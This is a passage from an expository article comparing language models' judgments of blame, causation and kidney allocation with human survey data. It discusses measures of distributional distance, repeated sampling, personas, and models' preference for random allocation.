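| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 6.06 | 6.78 | 0.72 |

People and both models judged the machine more harshly than the human driver on both causation and blame, and the difference was larger for blame. GPT-4's difference in blame was about twice as large as people's because it blamed the human driver much less than they did. It blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did.

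The standardised effects exaggerate the contrast further. Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 0.59 for people and 3.05 for GPT-4, about five times as large. Much of this gap arises because GPT-4's repeated answers varied far less than people's answers, so differences in scale points are the better comparison here.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the apparent bias. In the Chinese replication and the new story, the questions about the machine referred to "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while those about the human referred only to the driver. A company that designed a faulty system might deserve more blame than a driver who had a second to react. In the American replication, the question referred only to the car, and the models' explanations often assigned some of the responsibility to its developers and operators.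 It might be fairer to compare the manufacturer with the supermarket chain that employed the driver.

The new story also resembles the earlier ones, so it rules out word-for-word recall but not learning from similar cases. Matching ratings also don't show that people and models have the same reasons for their judgments. People reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash in the Chinese experiment but not in the new one, so emotion cannot easily explain both results, even for people.

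### From responsibility to treatment

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a more recent study, follows judgments through to a decision. It used stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. The study compared human answers from Chan and colleagues (2024) with those of 12 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models. It tested seven of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

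People and models agreed closely that Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Models with reasoning also gave ratings close to people's for B's responsibility for the disease and for missing the transplant, while models without reasoning gave lower ratings on both. When B had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis, both people and models rated B less responsible for missing the transplant and, to a lesser extent, for the disease, but their ratings of B's responsibility for the behaviour hardly changed.

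Another set of stories asked who should get the kidney:

| | Chose Patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

Most of the models chose at random between the patients. They also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Hosseini and colleagues inspected the reasoning of models that held B highly responsible but still chose at random. In most cases, the models acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. Such reasoning may not show what determined the answer, but the fairness ratings support the same explanation. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" made little difference.

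Some models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but chose Patient B in about 20% of cases, compared with 3.2% for people. An average over models is therefore no substitute for testing the particular model a hospital or researcher plans to use.

The gap between judgment and allocation is not necessarily a fault. Many people think medicine should not punish patients for their habits, and Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the human majority is right. But a researcher who measured only the models' judgments of responsibility for the behaviour would have predicted their allocations badly.

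What Patient B knew also affected people's and models' judgments differently. People's ratings hardly changed when B had no access to information about the risks, while models assigned B much less responsibility and fault. Models treated false advice, whether from a person or an AI agent, much like a lack of information. The human result is surprising, given how much knowledge matters in other experiments. Perhaps participants did not believe that anyone could be unaware that heavy drinking or smoking is harmful, whatever the story said. Asking participants what B could have known would have tested this.

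Models were much less willing than people to say that it was B's fault that B did not receive the kidney, even though many models had called B responsible for it. People's judgments showed no comparable difference between "fault" and "responsible". However, the two words appeared in separate sets of stories with different rating scales, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

An additional test, without human data, used a story in which smoking had not caused the patient's hip disease but made recovery from surgery harder. The models judged the smoker much less responsible for the disease than in the kidney and lung cancer stories, yet they gave the treatment to the non-smoker slightly more often (23%, against 16% in the kidney story and 12% in the lung cancer story). The increase was not significant across models, but it is consistent with causal responsibility for an illness being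 only one possible reason to favour a patient.

### Varying intent and outcome separately

To compare these judgments properly, researchers need stories in which the agent's state of mind and the outcome vary independently. Suppose a café worker puts peanut sauce on a customer's meal. She either knows about the customer's allergy or does not, and the customer either eats the meal and falls ill or notices the sauce in time. Comparing the versions with the same outcome shows the effect of her knowledge, and comparing those with the same knowledge shows the effect of the outcome. These invented ratings run from 0 to 100:

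| Version | Wrongness, people | Blame, people | Blame, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew, customer fell ill | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Knew, customer unharmed | 84 | 66 | 84 |
| Did not know, customer fell ill | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Did not know, customer unharmed | 18 | 14 | 18 |

The model's blame ratings correlate with people's at .89, but the illness raises people's blame ratings by 30 points on average and the model's by only 6. The model's answers to the blame question match people's wrongness ratings. A researcher would have to ask about both blame and wrongness to detect this.

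The causal question makes sense only in the two versions where the customer falls ill. The physical events are the same in both, so if the worker's knowledge changes the answer to "Did she cause the illness?", something other than her physical contribution is affecting the answer. Asking some participants whether her act was "a cause" and others whether it was "the cause" would show how much the wording affects their judgments. A further version that replaces the worker with a faulty sauce dispenser would help to show whether abnormality still affects causal judgments when there is nobody at the counter to blame.

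As with reversed questions, each participant should answer only one of these, and a model should get each in a new conversation. Chu and colleagues asked their questions in the same chat, so an early answer could have influenced a later one. Hosseini and colleagues also kept the questions together, to match the human procedure, but they found broadly the same results when they repeated the test with each question alone.

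## Comparing disagreement and indecision

Suppose everyone rates one act 0 on a scale from −4 to 4, while half of people rate another act −3 and half rate it 3. Both acts average 0, so a model that rates both 0 matches the averages exactly but misses the disagreement over the second act. To detect this, researchers have to compare the share of people who gave each answer with the share the model gives or predicts.

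### Two measures of distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one set into the other, so 0 means the two sets are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

Earth mover's distance also counts how far one group's answers would have to move to match the other's. On an ordered scale, it is the smallest possible total of share moved times number of steps. A quick way to calculate it is to find the absolute difference between the two groups' total shares up to and including each option, then add up these differences.

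In this invented example, 50% of people answer yes, 20% are unsure and 30% answer no. The table shows how far several models would be from this distribution.

| Model's shares (yes, unsure, no) | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | .50 | .80 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | .80 | .80 |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | .10 | .10 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | .10 | .20 |

The model in the first row gives the most popular answer every time, but its distance is still .50. The last two models each misplace 10% of their answers, the first between "unsure" and "yes" and the second between "no" and "yes", which is twice as far. Earth mover's distance is therefore more informative for ratings, but it makes sense only if the options have a real order, and "unsure" isn't halfway between "yes" and "no" if it means that a reader did not understand the story.

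Both distances have a noise floor. With 100 people and the split above, a model that predicted the population's shares perfectly would still have an average total variation distance of about .05 from the sample. With 25 people, the number who judged each MoCa story, the average would be about .11, so the third model could not be distinguished from a perfect one on a single story. The floor is also higher when there are more options, and is roughly .09 for 100 ratings on a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.35.

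### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

Repeated sampling is the easiest way to get a set of shares from a model. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2024) used this method, and Dillion and colleagues cite it among several studies from that year that found repeated answers to be much less diverse than human judgments. The models in those studies are now old, but Hosseini and colleagues found something similar in 2026. They ran each model ten times per condition at a temperature of 1, treating each run as a new participant. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, on scales with five or seven options.

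Even when a model's answers vary as much as people's, they may not be related across questions in the same way. People disagree largely because they have different values and experiences, which also affect their answers to other questions. Suppose half of people would accept a lie to spare a friend's feelings, half would accept a lie to spare a colleague's, and they are mostly the same people, so nearly half would accept both. A model that says yes half the time to each question, in separate conversations, would match both shares but accept both lies only a quarter of the time, because its answers don't come from individuals who are consistently lenient or strict.

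For this reason, Hosseini and colleagues counted each model's average as one observation in their main comparisons, rather than treating its ten runs as ten participants.

### Asking for the spread directly

A researcher can instead ask the model how people's answers are distributed. Dillion and colleagues compared this approach to repeated sampling on their 144 moral scenarios, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B.

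| Method | What the model provides | How the researchers obtained the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One rating, 500 times, at a temperature of 1 | Counted the ratings |
| Stated shares | The probability that a participant would choose each of the nine ratings | Used them as given |
| Mean and standard deviation | Its estimates of the human average and spread | Drew 1,000 ratings from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale |
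| Expanded description | The same, plus how lopsided the answers are, how heavy the tails are, and any separate peaks | Simulated ratings from the description |
| Combined method | Nothing further | Averaged the shares from the stated-share and mean-and-deviation methods |

Repeated sampling was consistently among the worst methods, but no single alternative was best for every model:

| Model | Closest to people |
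|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mean and standard deviation |
| GPT-4o-mini | Combined method by total variation distance; mean and standard deviation by earth mover's distance |
| GPT-5 | Combined method and stated shares |
| Qwen-3-32B | Expanded description, and mean and standard deviation |

Stating nine probabilities that add up to one is harder than estimating a standard deviation, and GPT-3.5 did it poorly. Qwen gave usable probabilities for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, compared with 132 for the mean and standard deviation and 142 for the expanded description. Missing outputs can distort a comparison if a model fails mainly on the difficult scenarios, so Dillion and colleagues repeated the analysis on scenarios for which every method had worked, which left 73 for Qwen. All the alternatives still beat repeated sampling on total variation distance, but only the expanded description did so on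 earth mover's distance. The alternatives' advantage over repeated sampling is therefore less secure for Qwen than for the GPT models.

A bell curve based on the mean and standard deviation also has only one peak, so it can't show a split between two opposing answers. For the act that half of people rate −3 and half rate 3, a model could give the correct mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3, but the resulting curve would put only about a fifth of the answers on −3 and 3, for a total variation distance of about .80. Stated shares can represent a divided population, so they are better for contested stories if the model can produce them reliably.

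### Judging an act and forecasting people

The methods differ in their questions as well as in how they collect answers. For the moral scenarios, the model gave its own rating of the act under repeated sampling, but answered questions about human participants under the other methods. Some of the improvement may come from this change of question. A model asked for its own rating may rate an act as very wrong every time, even if some people disagree.

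The survey on family values is a better comparison because its repeated prompt was to answer as one randomly selected participant. Repeated sampling was still the worst method for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, within individual countries and for the pooled sample. The combined method had the lowest earth mover's distance in 21 of the 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and in 26 for Llama. This is fairly good evidence that asking for the distribution helps even when both prompts are about people, probably because a model playing a random participant tends to pick a typical one each time.

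A forecast of human disagreement needs to name a population, since "people" could mean American adults or readers of an advice forum. Researchers can request the forecast once at a temperature of 0, because the disagreement is described in the answer and does not depend on random word choices. The forecast is also a factual claim, so human data can show that it is wrong even if the model's moral view is reasonable.

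Forecasts also need a baseline, and a simple one is the average of the human distributions for all the other stories in the set. If a model's stated shares are no closer to people's answers than this average is, the model has learned roughly how people use the scale but nothing about which stories divide them.

### Predicting disagreement and error

Dillion and colleagues also tested whether the GPT models could predict which scenarios people would disagree about and when the models' own ratings would be wrong. For each scenario, the models estimated the standard deviation of human ratings and reported their confidence in their own rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives correlations across the 144 scenarios.

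| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated and actual standard deviation of human ratings | .32 | .35 | .53 |
| Confidence and actual standard deviation | −.22 | −.32 | −.44 |
| Confidence and the model's error on the human average | −.21 | .20 | −.02 |
| Confidence and total variation distance | .28 | .00 | −.39 |

All three models partly predicted human disagreement, and GPT-5 did so best. A correlation of .53 is useful for choosing which stories to pilot, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model might achieve some of that correlation just by predicting less disagreement about extreme acts, so researchers should check how much better the model predicts disagreement than that simple rule does.

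Confidence was a poor guide to error on the average. Higher confidence went with larger errors for GPT-4o-mini and had essentially no relationship with error for GPT-5. GPT-5's confidence did predict how well its stated shares matched people's, but this may not be a separate ability, since it was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed. In the family survey, greater confidence went with larger errors on the international averages for GPT-4.1 (correlation .35) and with smaller ones for Llama (−.39). Depending on the model, a researcher who kept only the confident answers could therefore be left with less accurate ones.

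### Personas

Telling a model to answer as different people is an attempt to restore the variation that repeated sampling lacks. In the MoCa study, Nie and colleagues used 25 short descriptions of people, such as one saying that Jane Smith is a liberal activist. They tested one version of GPT-3.5 on the moral stories and another on the causal ones. The table gives the percentage of stories on which the model and people reached the same verdict out of three possible ones.

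| | Moral stories | Causal stories |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| Best persona | 37.1% | 42.7% |
| Worst persona | 18.5% | 37.2% |
| Average over all personas | 28.9% | 39.7% |

The best and worst personas were 18.6 points apart on the moral stories but only 5.5 points apart on the causal ones. This makes sense if a person's politics or outlook affects what they consider permissible more than what they think caused an accident. However, the comparison also involves two different models. Choosing the best of 25 personas after seeing the results overstates how well it performs, so anyone who wanted to use it would have to test it on new stories.

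Averaging over the personas reduced the mean absolute error on the causal stories from .41 to .31 and the cross-entropy from 1.39 to .73, although agreement on verdicts fell slightly. The personas apparently made an overconfident model less extreme. But a cross-entropy of .73 is still worse than the .69 for always answering .5, so the personas did not reproduce the pattern of human disagreement.

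Dillion and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, using personas based on real people. They took 500 participants from each of the 32 countries in the family survey, gave Llama 3.3 each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of area, and had it predict that person's answers to 36 questions. Across about 547,000 predictions, the correlation with the actual answers was .28 and the mean squared error was 1.84, which means predictions were typically off by nearly 1.4 scale points.

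Even the .28 probably overstates how well Llama distinguished individuals because, as in the comparison of countries, some of it reflects how popular each statement is in general. Subtracting each country's average answer to each question before calculating the correlation would remove this problem. Calculating the correlation separately for each participant, as Dillion and colleagues also did, does not. A low correlation after this correction would not necessarily indicate a flaw in the model, since two people of the same age, sex, religion and education often disagree. Researchers should therefore compare the model with an ordinary statistical prediction from the same details.

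Pooling the persona answers gave shares closer to people's than repeated sampling did, but not as close as the best direct methods did. For each question and country, 500 persona predictions therefore did worse than asking the model once for the shares and once for the standard deviation.

### Who should get the kidney

The discussion so far concerns disagreement between people, but one person can also be undecided. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues examined both disagreement and indecision in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which they presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

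Each question describes two patients who need the same kidney. The human answers came from earlier studies of kidney allocation. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis or number of dependents. Nine of the 14 pairs varied only one trait, and the other five required a trade-off. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

People chose against the majority in 17.3% of their answers. The models' rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 6.2% for Claude. Raising the temperature did not produce human-like disagreement. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 pairs.

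The models were nearly unanimous, but their preferences were not always stable. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed Claude's preferred patient on about five of the 14 pairs, and reordering the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient on about six. Nearly all these changes involved pairs in which the patients had different numbers of dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences did not change under any of these variations.

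In the temperature test, one pair differed only in drinking. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker at a temperature of 1 and always chose the heavier drinker at 0 and 2. Temperature is very unlikely to have caused the same two reversals in four models. A change in the prompt or in the coding of the answers between runs seems more likely, so the apparent effect of temperature on this pair is not reliable.

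Dickerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that one model is not a population, and reply that they are not treating it as one. A hospital or website may put the same question to a single model thousands of times, so it is fair to ask whether its answers reflect the range of human opinion. This is a good reason to measure the difference, but it doesn't follow that the model should copy human variation. A model that did so would give identical patients different recommendations by chance. Dickerson and colleagues' suggestion that systems show several plausible recommendations with their frequencies is better, because every user would then see the same disagreement.

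### The weight on single traits

The second experiment combined three traits, each with two values: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day), and health (no other major illness, or skin cancer in remission). This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared 289 people with 30 runs of each model, and ranked the patients by how often each was chosen.

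People and models agreed on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked patients. For the patients ranked in between, people generally put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. The models also made fewer trade-offs between traits. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient regardless of other traits, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the younger patient but might choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer.

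A lexicographic rule uses one trait to decide and others only to break ties. It is named after the way dictionaries order words, starting with the first letter. Such a rule can match most human choices but still fail badly when the main trait favours one patient and several lesser considerations all favour the other.

These priorities also depended on the procedure. Dickerson and colleagues normally gave the models their earlier questions and answers, as participants would remember theirs. When they removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude switched from putting drinking first to putting age first, so neither priority should be described simply as the model's own.

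A third experiment used pairs of patients that earlier research had found either clear or controversial. Where more than 90% of people typically agreed, the models agreed with them. In several controversial cases, most of the models preferred the patient that most people rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting. The gap in these cases therefore comes partly from different priorities and partly from a lack of variation.

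### Flipping a coin

The researchers then repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it across the whole range of pairs, but the models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". This changed the responses of Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but indecision remained rare.

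The models' indecision, when it appeared, could be as uniform as their other answers. When it wasn't shown the earlier questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose to flip a coin every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking, which looks more like a fixed answer than hesitation.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, made the models use the coin more often. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. With the coin available, fine-tuning raised the share of decisions that Qwen-3-14B predicted correctly from 45% to 66%, about the same as for simple statistical models trained on the same data. The researchers conclude that the models' indecision still did not match people's, because over 60% of the models' coin flips were on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed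 over 75% of people's coin flips.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the training examples described the patients but not the person deciding. Suppose 25% of people flip a coin on every pair, and a model flips exactly as often. Because the model has no information about which people are undecided, 75% of its flips would fall on decisions where the person didn't flip, and it would miss 75% of people's flips, even though its overall rate matched theirs. Comparing the model's shares with people's for each pair would be a better test.

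The 2026 study by Hosseini and colleagues, which shares three authors with this one, found the opposite pattern in newer models. These models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials, compared with about 29% for people, so the total variation distance was at least .53, whatever the shares of the other responses. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the scenario, in which the patients had equal prospects and differed only in past behaviour, which most models declined to act on. This is plausible, but most of the models also differed between the two studies. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both, so giving it both sets of stories under the same conditions would help separate the two explanations.

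Choosing the coin can express different attitudes. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may avoid a decision because they don't want to accept agency for it. Someone else may flip a coin because the patients seem equally deserving, or because a lottery seems the only fair procedure. A model that chooses the lottery in every run has a firm view about fairness and is not undecided. Researchers who want to measure indecision should first ask people and models for a choice, then ask in separate questions how difficult it was and why they chose the coin.
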